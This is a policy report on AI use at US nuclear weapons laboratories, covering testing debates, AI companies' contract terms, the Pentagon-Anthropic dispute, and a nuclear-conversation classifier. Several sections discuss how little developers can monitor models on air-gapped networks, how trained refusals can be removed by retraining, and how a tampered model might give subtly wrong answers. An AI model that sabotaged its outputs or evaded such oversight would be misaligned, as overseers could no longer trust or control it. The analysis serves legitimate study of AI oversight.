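The two novel weapons due by 2028 could fall into the third row, since "novel" may refer to the vehicle or the mission rather than the nuclear parts. A Senate defence bill has the same ambiguity, as it would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The committee behind the bill also asked NNSA, as separate items, for briefings on AI in weapon design and on readiness for explosive tests.

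A test would not settle everything about a new design, because it covers one device in one set of conditions. The result would improve the code for similar designs, but a search could soon move beyond those as well. A very small nuclear test would reveal less. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA and Sandia, thinks low-yield tests would provide additional information but that stockpile stewardship doesn't need them, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). Her judgement concerns the existing stockpile and doesn't rule out a need to test a very different design.

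In an argument summarised by the Congressional Research Service, former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker opposes resuming tests on strategic grounds. The United States has done many more tests than Russia or China and has much better computational tools, so a return to testing would help them catch up. By this reasoning, the United States has more to lose from new tests if AI widens its lead in simulation.

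A useful test would also take time to prepare. NNSA would need 24 to 36 months for an underground explosion, or six to ten months for a simple one, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 38*. The government's 36-month standard assumes a weapon from the existing stockpile and limited instruments. Designers who wanted to correct their codes for a new kind of warhead would probably need longer, because they would have to build the device and surround it with detectors. They would learn much less from a simple test, though it could send a political message.

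### The president's order and what followed

On October 29, 2025, Trump announced on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes, and that the process would begin immediately. Two days later he told CBS that the country had to test its weapons because "otherwise you don't really know how they're gonna work" (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). His claim contradicts the premise of stockpile stewardship, and it would apply as much to a warhead with a long test record as to an untested design.

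Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave a much milder explanation on November 2. He expected "system tests" with "noncritical explosions" (Madhani, 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*). These would check that the other parts of a weapon set up the nuclear explosion correctly, without causing one. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, takes him to mean subcritical experiments, but his description also fits hydrodynamic tests. The laboratories were already doing both, and Wright said the work would help make replacement weapons better than the old ones.

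In February 2026, State Department officials described something closer to real nuclear testing. Tom DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' testing moratoria. The Hoover Institution concludes that comparable American tests could produce nuclear explosions as large as Russia's and China's. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions but spoke of a "level playing field", according to SpaceWar. He said the president would decide the timing.

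*US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) quotes DiNanno as also accusing China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and of hiding a test it had already carried out. The officials based the claim partly on a seismic signal recorded in June 2020 by a station in the test-ban treaty's network, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. China called the allegations "outright lies". Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, had already written in an online statement quoted by McKenzie that such accusations were unsubstantiated and that very small tests do little to advance a weapons programme.

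American law gives the moratorium little protection. The 1992 act prohibits underground tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state conducts one, and several have since. In practice, the main restraints on testing are the president's judgement and the advice he receives. Williams told the Senate during his 2025 confirmation that he "would not advise testing" above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself.

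The yearly assessment by the three laboratory directors is the official way to determine whether a test is technically necessary. At a Senate hearing on May 13, 2026, Wright said that the directors and the commander of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable on the basis of non-explosive testing, TASS reports. He saw no need for explosive tests but said the president might have "other reasons" to order one. ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) gives the same account of his position. The directors' judgement is strong evidence that existing weapons don't need explosive tests, but it can't show whether the directors would certify an unfamiliar design from an AI search.

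In September 2026, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Trump's instruction to start preparing nuclear tests directly threatened the moratorium (RT, *Захарова*, 2026). It is unclear whether she meant the 2025 order or a newer one. Six days later, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada, in what NNSA (2026) describes as a non-nuclear experiment to improve the US ability to detect small nuclear explosions.

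By October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). If the visits included test sites, they might help settle the accusations officials have used to justify testing "on an equal basis". In early October, just over eleven months after Trump's order, the United States had still not announced an explosive nuclear test.

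## Who limits and checks these uses?

The laboratories and NNSA are the main check on how weapon designers use AI. The companies that supply the models can set contract terms and train them to refuse some requests, but they cannot watch what happens on a classified network. Congress can ask questions and withhold money, and the public sees very little.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
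|---|---|---|
| AI company | Whatever the laboratory shows its cleared staff | Delivery of new models, and some requests through training before delivery |
| Laboratory and NNSA | Everything on their own network, if they keep logs | Any use |
| The other design laboratory | Finished analyses, during peer review | Nothing directly, but it can dispute a result |
| Congress | Budget requests, briefings and classified reports | Funding |
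| Government Accountability Office | Records and interviews | Nothing directly |
| Campaign groups | Published documents | Some construction, through lawsuits |

### The companies' terms

OpenAI promised in January 2025 to review nuclear uses selectively, but this is not a firm limit because the company did not specify who would do the review, what sort of use would fail it, or what would happen if a laboratory went ahead anyway. OpenAI's cleared researchers advise on safety but cannot veto a use.

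OpenAI's general usage policy, as revised in October 2025, bars customers from using its services to develop weapons, including nuclear ones. Since developing nuclear weapons is the laboratories' job, either the laboratories work under separate terms or both sides think the ban doesn't apply to a government maintaining its own arsenal. Outsiders can't tell which, because the contract isn't public.

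Other companies have also loosened their limits. In February 2025, Google removed from its principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, negotiates special terms for governments. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, neither of which involves designing warheads.

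### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The two prohibitions led to a dispute that reached the weapons laboratories. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that no supplier would hold a veto over his department, and gave it three days to agree. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

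Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was then available across Lawrence Livermore. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from enforcing Trump's order while the case continued. The judge ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. MeriTalk reports that the August ruling also went against eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy, that had issued final orders to stop using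 Anthropic's products.

In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

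NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, so the laboratories can probably use Claude for their own work, though perhaps not for work the Pentagon pays for. Anthropic's relations with the department seem to have recovered, since the company joined the October 2026 offer of AI tools and credits for the department's research. Anthropic also has a multi-year partnership with the department under the Genesis Mission, which could affect all 17 national laboratories. The partnership's listed areas are energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, and do not include weapons.

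The laboratories learned from the dispute that they could lose a model within days for reasons unconnected with their work, which is an argument for keeping installed copies from more than one company. AI companies also learned that they could lose business across the government by insisting on a limit. If the Department of Energy adopted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, a supplier would have no contractual grounds for objecting to warhead design, because Congress has assigned that work to NNSA by law.

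The case did not test whether a company could refuse to help design a warhead. The closest the two sides came to that question was an argument, which Salem recounts from the Washington Post, over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile aimed at the United States.

### What a company can observe behind an air gap

A company can't observe how people use its model on an air-gapped network unless somebody carries the information out. The best evidence comes from the Anthropic case, in which both sides accepted that the company's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, that it had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version of the model includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company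 also told the appeals court that it has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

These facts concern Pentagon systems, but OpenAI is probably in much the same position with Venado, which has no connection through which the company could monitor its model or switch it off.

A company can still influence a model before delivery by training it to refuse certain requests. The refusals stay in the weights and work without a connection. According to Stanciuc, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model.

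Refusals are a crude way to limit how a weapons laboratory uses AI. A model that refused all questions about nuclear weapons would be useless to the people who maintain them. A model meant to help with old warheads but not new ones would often have no reliable way to distinguish the two, because the physics is the same and a question about how a metal flows could arise in work on either. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to remove the refusals, unless the contract forbids it.

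OpenAI's cleared researchers could observe more if the laboratory let them read a random sample of the questions staff ask, though they would probably still miss rare uses. If they read 200 questions a month and 1% of all questions concerned new warhead designs, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one in a given month. If only one question in 10,000 did, the chance would be 2%. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has announced such an arrangement.

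### Information that is secret from birth

Secrecy law restricts the laboratories more tightly than any company's terms do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone creates it, so lawyers often call it "born secret".

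The government has even applied the rule to people who never had access to secrets. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the higher courts never decided whether the law can apply to such people.

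Read literally, the law also covers text that an AI model produces. If a public chatbot worked out a correct and still secret fact about a warhead, the answer would be Restricted Data on a commercial server, and probably neither the user nor the company would know. The government could hardly tell them without confirming that the answer was right. On a classified network like Venado's, a secret answer is already in a suitable place, but a trained reviewer must still check it before staff take it off the network.

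Training a model on Restricted Data creates more security problems than letting it read a secret document. Language models can memorise passages from their training data, so the laboratory would have to guard the new weights as closely as the documents and couldn't return them to the company. It would also be harder to limit what each employee sees. Designers have access only to the secrets they need for their work. A document system can enforce this by hiding files, but nobody can yet reliably hide a fact inside a set of weights. It is therefore simpler to leave the weights unchanged and give the model only documents that the person asking may read.

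Federal rules also let officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the separate items do not. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. After about three years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

AI could make such combinations much easier to find. A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs. A person comparing one pair a minute, eight hours a day, would need about four working years to check them all, but a model could do it quickly. The same ability could help the government find risky combinations before it releases documents. But it complicates the Genesis plan to make old weapons records searchable, because one query could bring together facts that the laboratories had kept in separate files for good reason.

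### Protecting the weights

A laboratory that installs a commercial model has to protect both its own secrets and the developer's model weights. Stolen weights would save a rival much of the cost of developing a model. A copy of o3 trained on weapons data would be worth far more to a foreign government than the original.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, warns that air-gapped networks can still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection. But according to the commentary, intruders will probably prefer easier targets, such as shared cloud systems and partners with weaker security. The Chinese group Silk Typhoon has already used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. By this reasoning, the unclassified research around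 the weapons programme is at greater risk than Venado, and every new partner in the Genesis Mission gives intruders another way in.

The laboratories also need to know that nobody has tampered with a model before it arrives. A compromised model might work normally on most subjects and give slightly wrong answers on a few. The Pentagon based its case against Anthropic partly on a fear of sabotage. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the company would sabotage its models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The laboratories can't inspect the inner workings of any of these models well enough to rule out tampering, but they can check that the files match those the company sent and test the model on problems they have already solved.

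### A filter for everyone else

While the laboratories were adopting commercial models, NNSA helped keep the public from using one to develop nuclear weapons. Its staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment. They then worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign.

NNSA could not reveal its secrets to Anthropic, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from NNSA's examples (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the labels, and the two sides refined the system over several rounds.

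Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. A set of 300 would then contain about 81 benign prompts and 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11.

Real conversations are very different from that mixture, and 81 benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were nearly 4%, a test of that size would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous and the false alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

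When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it mistakenly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were a fairer test than the artificial ones, although the testers were deliberately provocative in a way that a careful weapon-builder would not be.

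Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model that was not trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal any, which would make the classifier pointless. Her argument is strong for measurements and manufacturing details that exist only in classified files, but weaker for secrets that someone could work out from public information, as Livermore's three physicists did. That possibility was one reason Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network.

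NNSA helps a company block the public's questions about nuclear weapons, while NNSA's own laboratories use similar models in weapons work. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The classifier that blocks these questions does not limit what governments that already have nuclear weapons can do, and on a weapons laboratory's network it would flag much of the routine work.

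### Rules, Congress and missing documents

Most federal rules on AI don't cover this work. White House guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to test and monitor AI that could seriously affect people, but it exempts national security systems. A memorandum that President Biden signed in 2024 asked the Department of Energy and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Such tests check whether a model might give out dangerous information, not whether a weapon designer should rely on it. Congress has declared that AI must not weaken human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that policy doesn't cover weapon design.

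In August 2026 the US Department of Energy issued new operating directives for its laboratories and plants, which *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (US Department of Energy, 2026) presents as part of a broader modernisation. The most important checks on AI-assisted design are still the older ones: tests of the codes, peer review between Livermore and Los Alamos, and the laboratory directors' yearly letters.

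Congress could do more to check these uses than any other outside body, since it funds the programme and its committees can receive classified briefings. A Senate committee has already asked for a briefing on AI in weapon design. GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, could ask for the data behind NNSA's claims about the Aires Tide flight test vehicle. However, GAO's published warhead audits deal mainly with management, and it can only recommend changes.

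Critics complain that Congress often lacks the documents it needs. On February 19, 2026, the Los Alamos Study Group pointed out that NNSA's budget request for fiscal 2027 was already more than two weeks late. The previous year's request arrived very late and omitted the legally required spending plans for the following four years. The department had also not published its fiscal 2025 evaluations of the contractors that run the laboratories. Greg Mello, who leads the group, argues that Congress "largely rubber-stamps warhead budgets".

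The 2027 request came out late, which leaves committees less time to question it before they vote on the money. The missing evaluations also matter because they would be a natural place to record how well a laboratory had used AI.

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, worries that AI will make weapons work harder for outsiders to review. The public relies on safety analyses and environmental documents, but AI-assisted work may depend on classified data and company software that the public can't examine. The group wants independent validation, written standards for when staff may use AI, and clear responsibility for mistakes. It also wants Livermore to disclose the funding and any weapons connections of its Genesis projects. Livermore leads 10 of these projects and has joined 19 others.

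These requests are reasonable, and the laboratory could meet many of them without revealing secrets. The group's conclusion that Livermore's AI work must be mostly about weapons is less well supported. It relies on the fact that weapons account for about 89% of the laboratory's requested budget, but the same Genesis projects include particle physics and quantum technology. The group's most specific concern is that an AI summary could miss a hazard and lead managers to approve a job with too little protection for workers.

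Lawsuits give groups such as Tri-Valley CAREs some influence. In 2024 a federal judge ruled, in a case the group helped bring, that NNSA had not properly studied the alternatives to making pits at two sites. Environmental law could similarly force a review of a new supercomputing complex and its demand for water and electricity, but it gives nobody a right to review a warhead calculation.

The AI bills proposed in Congress in late 2026 are unlikely to limit how NNSA uses AI models on classified networks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking a model might keep it from reaching a laboratory, but the powers Transformer describes apply to the companies that develop models, not to NNSA's use of them.

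### Whose weapons the companies assess

AI companies publish assessments of whether their models could help someone make nuclear weapons, but these assessments mostly concern people and groups that don't already have such weapons. OpenAI tested o1, the model it first proposed for Venado, using only unclassified nuclear questions, and acknowledged that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's help. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risks from the list of dangers it tracks most closely to a list for further research. Google uses its 2025 framework to assess whether a model would help people with low to moderate resources cause severe harm.

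Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds. The lower one concerned help to people with a basic technical education, and the higher one concerned help to "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. The higher threshold could cover a country trying to build its first bomb, or perhaps a small nuclear power, but it hardly describes the United States.

The companies test whether a model would let someone do something they otherwise couldn't. By that standard, helping Los Alamos carries almost no risk, because the United States has been able to build nuclear weapons since 1945. AI could still help the United States design new types of weapon or field them sooner, which could matter a great deal to other countries. To assess this, a company would need to know how much faster designers work with its model, and only the laboratories could measure that.

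## How do Russia and China read these deployments, and could faster design fuel an arms race?

Little direct evidence shows how Russia and China see AI at the US weapons laboratories. Searches in Chinese turned up no official comment on the OpenAI agreement with Los Alamos, the Genesis Mission or the Aires Tide test vehicle, although Chinese officials often criticise US nuclear policy and sometimes US military AI. Russian outlets covered Aires Tide, mostly by retelling an American news story. Neither the lack of comment nor the coverage shows what either government thinks, because governments seldom reveal how they assess a rival's weapons laboratories. The case that faster design could fuel an arms race therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives.

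### Official statements and press coverage

The most authoritative Chinese statements are about nuclear weapons in general. In June 2026 Chen Xi, a defence ministry spokesman, responded to a Swedish institute's finding that China's arsenal was still growing. He said China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and does not take part in any nuclear arms race, according to Xinhua's *China's Nuclear Policy Has Always Been Stable, Consistent and Predictable* (2026). His colleague Zhang Xiaogang said much the same in February, when he denied the American claim that China had secretly tested a weapon in 2020. Xinhua ran his remarks under a headline calling the United States the greatest source of uncertainty for the international nuclear order.

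One Chinese foreign ministry comment concerns the pace of American nuclear work, though it does not mention AI. In December 2025, Reuters reported on a draft Pentagon study that found China had probably loaded more than 100 long-range missiles into its three newest silo fields. The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, said he did not know of the study, but that Washington used such "hype" as an excuse to speed up its own nuclear modernisation, according to the Global Times (2025).

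In November 2023 Wu Qian of China's defence ministry said that China opposes using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and that weapons should always stay under human control (Guangming Online, 2023). In March 2026 a reporter asked about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, and a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). All these statements were answers to questions, so one possible reason for the lack of comment on Los Alamos is that nobody asked about it.

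Chinese press coverage of the Genesis Mission has treated it largely as a contest in science. China Science Daily (2026) reported the first research awards in July, with reactor design and soil microbes as its examples, and did not mention weapons. It also reported that a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory said designing a new type of reactor usually takes about 15 years and that his team wanted to halve this with AI. A commentary on the business site Huxiu (2026) compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and asked whether the United States could build the world's fastest machine for scientific discovery. The Manhattan Project comparison came from Trump's executive order, so it isn't evidence of a separate Chinese suspicion.

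The Russian coverage is more directly about weapons. In June 2026 the state broadcaster RT retold a Fox News report on Aires Tide. RT's *Fox* (2026) mentions that Williams compared the project's importance to that of the Manhattan Project and expected the technology to speed up work on the arsenal. Lenta.ru (2026) went a little further and described the vehicle as a demonstration of how the American military intends to speed up nuclear weapons production with AI. Neither article quotes a Russian official, though officials may have commented elsewhere.

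Headlines in RT, Lenta.ru and Life.ru (2026), a site that receives money from Russia's communications ministry, call Aires Tide a flying vehicle "for nuclear tests". A Russian who read only the headline could easily think this meant test explosions, particularly after Trump's order to resume testing. The RT and Lenta.ru articles explain that the vehicle is for studying heat and vibration in flight, so the phrase is probably a clumsy translation of "nuclear test flight vehicle" and not an attempt to mislead.

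The most detailed Chinese analysis is *The Impact of US AI-Enabled Armaments on China-US Strategic Stability* (Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, 2025). It argues that American military AI damages both crisis stability, which is high when neither side would gain much by striking first, and arms race stability, which is high when one side's build-up gives the other little reason to follow. Its examples are mainly about finding missile launchers, advising commanders, missile defence and better aircraft, with almost nothing on warhead design. But the article came out of a project on AI in the US nuclear weapons field that Shanghai's social science fund paid for, so a Chinese public body considered the subject worth studying by 2023, well before o3 reached Venado.

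### Comparable work in China and Russia

China's counterpart to Los Alamos and Livermore is the China Academy of Engineering Physics, whose main site is in Mianyang, Sichuan province. Its Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing works on both warhead design and arms control, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Siegfried Hecker, a former Los Alamos director who opposes new nuclear tests, has visited weapons scientists in several countries.

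The Beijing institute has been strong in one of the methods the American laboratories use. Han Wang, a researcher there, helped create DeePMD, a widely used program for learned interatomic potentials, which estimate the forces between atoms. In 2020 he and colleagues in China and the United States won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for using it to simulate more than 100 million atoms on Summit, a supercomputer at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory. China's weapon designers have therefore had colleagues among the leaders in this field for years, although the prize-winning work modelled water and copper and doesn't reveal what the institute does with such methods in secret.

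The US Commerce Department has restricted exports to the academy since 1997. In 2015 it extended the restrictions to the Chinese institutions behind Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, because it believed that their machines were used for nuclear explosive work. Despite these controls, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the academy had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, largely from resellers. Denial can also unintentionally help the country it targets. Hecker thinks that the Chinese bomb programme did better after the Soviet Union stopped helping it in the late 1950s than it would have if it had remained dependent. China tested its first fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb only 32 months later.

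Russia designs its warheads at institutes in two closed cities, Sarov and Snezhinsk. The United States has restricted exports to both institutes since 1997. By 2011, Sarov had a supercomputer capable of about a quadrillion calculations a second. El Capitan is more than a thousand times faster than that machine, though Sarov has presumably bought or built newer ones since. There is no public information on how much either institute uses AI for weapon design.

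A foreign weapons laboratory would not need an agreement like OpenAI's with Los Alamos to use a language model. It could download one and run it on a closed network without telling the company that made it. Models anyone can download are not far behind the leading commercial ones, according to *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by two Los Alamos staff members and a guest scientist. The paper also describes Chinese AI companies as tightly integrated with the armed forces. It offers as a "reasonable guess" that adversaries already run AI agents on large supercomputers, or soon will, and evaluate tens of thousands of ideas for military technology each week.

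That guess fits codebreaking better than it fits warheads. The paper's argument depends on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding an algorithm for factoring large numbers. A thousand candidates might cost a few hundred dollars to generate and test, so a very low success rate is acceptable. A computer can also score a simulated warhead easily, but the score is hard to trust without a nuclear explosion. Chinese and Russian designers face the same problem, and China has far fewer past nuclear tests to check its simulations against.

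### Why a rival might assume the worst

Los Alamos has announced that OpenAI's o3 runs on a classified machine there, but foreign analysts can't see what weapon designers ask it. Williams stresses that only the US government has access to the model's outputs on the laboratories' air-gapped computers. This protects secrets, but it also means that Russia and China can't tell whether a model is drafting safety paperwork or searching for new warheads.

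Even with inside information, Russia and China would have trouble judging how much AI contributed to Aires Tide, since Americans themselves have struggled to separate its contribution from that of 3D printing. Ding and Jiang, writing from outside the laboratories, seem to have had the same problem and given AI too much credit. They cite new warhead components that time the explosion more precisely as a possible example of AI upgrades to US nuclear weapons. The titles of the two articles they cite for this refer to sensors and to the "redesigned brains" of the W88 warhead, which is an ordinary electronics upgrade.

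American officials add to the impression of speed. NNSA advertised Aires Tide as having gone from system design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline". Wilden reports that Williams promised innovations "at speed" at the January 2026 summit, and Williams has since written that Genesis will improve warhead designs and accelerate production. These statements are meant for Congress and the public as much as for Moscow and Beijing, and NNSA has good reasons to make its progress sound impressive when it asks Congress for money. A foreign analyst might suspect some exaggeration, but it would be risky to dismiss the claims entirely.

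For an analyst, underestimating American progress is worse than overestimating it, because an overestimate wastes money on an unnecessary response, while an underestimate may leave the analyst's country without an answer to a new weapon. Ding and Jiang cite the Chinese arms control specialist Li Bin for the idea that countries are more likely to arm because they feel threatened than because of the threat itself. Secrecy could therefore lead other countries to arm even if the laboratories are doing nothing alarming.

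Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos reason the same way. They warn that the absence of public breakthroughs abroad should not reassure anyone, because other countries would keep them secret. They want the American laboratories to explore new threats on a large scale, since "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know" what AI agents can invent. The argument is sensible from a defender's point of view, but a foreign observer would see a weapons laboratory using a supercomputer to look for new weapons, and could not confirm that the purpose was only to anticipate what others might build.

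### Williams's argument for speed

Williams denies that any of this amounts to an arms race. He writes that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on advanced science and manufacturing. By his account, the means to field tailored nuclear weapons quickly gives rivals less reason to seek an advantage with novel weapons of their own. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises, some of which he leaves unstated:

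1. A country develops a novel nuclear weapon partly for the advantage it will enjoy until others respond.
2. The sooner the United States can field an answer, the shorter that period of advantage.
3. AI and advanced manufacturing will let the United States field an answer quickly.
4. Rivals will notice this ability and believe in it.
5. They will then give up their novel weapons instead of developing them faster or choosing different ones.

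The first two are reasonable, and a simple example shows how they could work. Suppose a new weapon costs a rival 8 units and brings 1 unit of advantage for every year that the United States has no answer. If the answer takes 14 years, the rival gains 14 units, more than it spent, so it goes ahead. If the answer takes five years, the rival gains only 5 units and has no reason to start.

The example doesn't hold if the rival wants the weapon for another reason. When Vladimir Putin presented a group of unusual Russian nuclear delivery systems in 2018, he described them as an answer to American missile defence. Such a weapon is useful to Russia as long as it can get past interceptors, whether or not the United States fields something novel. If it provides 1 unit of value a year over 30 years of service, a quickly designed American warhead would remove little of that value, though a better interceptor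 might remove much more.

Williams relies on Aires Tide for the third premise, presenting it as a proof of concept. It showed that a team could build a test vehicle quickly, but he acknowledges that thermonuclear warheads take years and that no "silver bullet" will solve this. NNSA's plan to demonstrate two novel weapons by the end of 2028 will be a better test of the premise.

Premise four conflicts with secrecy. An ability can deter only people who know about it, so NNSA has to show enough to be believed. Putting Aires Tide on the National Mall may have helped with this, intentionally or not. But people can see from a display that design is fast without learning how the US will use that speed, and this uncertainty makes the fifth premise doubtful. A rival that believes the US can design weapons quickly might drop a project, as Williams hopes. It might equally copy the method, build more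 of the weapons it already has, or hide its next weapon better.

Williams's distinction between an arms race and a capability race has some substance. In an arms race, countries compete in the weapons they have. A country that only kept its laboratories and factories ready could compete in capability without adding warheads. Speed might even let it keep fewer spares, because it could replace warheads quickly. But in the same article Williams says he is also pressing for "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions, and rivals will plan against those weapons once they exist.

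US and Chinese officials now say, perhaps sincerely, that their own country isn't in an arms race, while each side criticises the other's growing forces.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One country's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second country's response then seems to confirm the first one's fears. In a 1978 article that Ding and Jiang cite, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when both attacking is easier than defending and others can't distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones.

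AI-assisted design clearly meets the first condition, since the same tools can be used for both old and new warheads. By comparison, a country that builds bomb shelters reveals a good deal about its purpose.

The second condition is less clear. Designing a warhead in five years instead of 14 doesn't by itself make a first strike more attractive, since the other side can still retaliate with the weapons it already has. The effect depends on what the new weapon does. A more reliable copy of an old warhead changes very little, but a bomb that can reach a deeply buried command post might make leaders fear losing control of their forces. One of NNSA's three proposed future weapons is probably a bunker-destroying bomb.

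Williams's argument and the security dilemma both start from the fact that rivals watch what the United States can do. Williams expects this to discourage them, whereas Jervis's reasoning gives grounds to expect them to prepare. The response probably depends on the rival. A country that wanted a novel weapon for a temporary advantage may well be discouraged, while one that mainly fears for its ability to retaliate has more reason to arm.

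A recent exchange over AI and cyberattacks shows how the US and China can each see their own actions as a response to the other's. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking described its interest in AI reconnaissance of Chinese networks as a response "to what's coming out of China". When a Shenzhen television reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about this, the spokeswoman blamed American behaviour. The two countries have had no equally explicit exchange over warhead design.

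### How fast programmes use up warning time

A new weapon programme gives other countries some time between the moment they notice it and the moment the weapon is ready. Suppose a rival needs eight years to prepare an answer, such as a harder bunker or a new missile. If a programme takes T years and the rival notices it in year d, the time to spare is:

time to spare = (T − d) − 8

The 14 years in the table are the W87-1's approximate schedule, and the 11.3 years come from the earlier example of faster calculation. The five-year programme represents a small batch of weapons that reuse old pits. The years of discovery are invented.

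| American programme | Length | Rival notices in | Years left | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 14 years | Year 4 | 10 | 2 years |
| Faster calculation | 11.3 years | Year 4 | 7.3 | −0.7 years |
| Small, fast programme | 5 years | Year 1 | 4 | −4 years |

At the present pace, the rival can watch the programme for two years after noticing it before starting a response. In that time it can find out what the weapon is for and perhaps negotiate. To respond in time to the five-year programme, it would have to start three years before the programme begins and four years before it has any evidence that the programme exists, so it could respond only to what it thinks the United States might do.

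The middle row shows that a modest gain can remove the spare time, though this result depends on when the rival discovers the programme. If the rival discovered the shorter programme after the same fraction of its length, in about year 3.2, it would have 8.1 years left, which is just enough.

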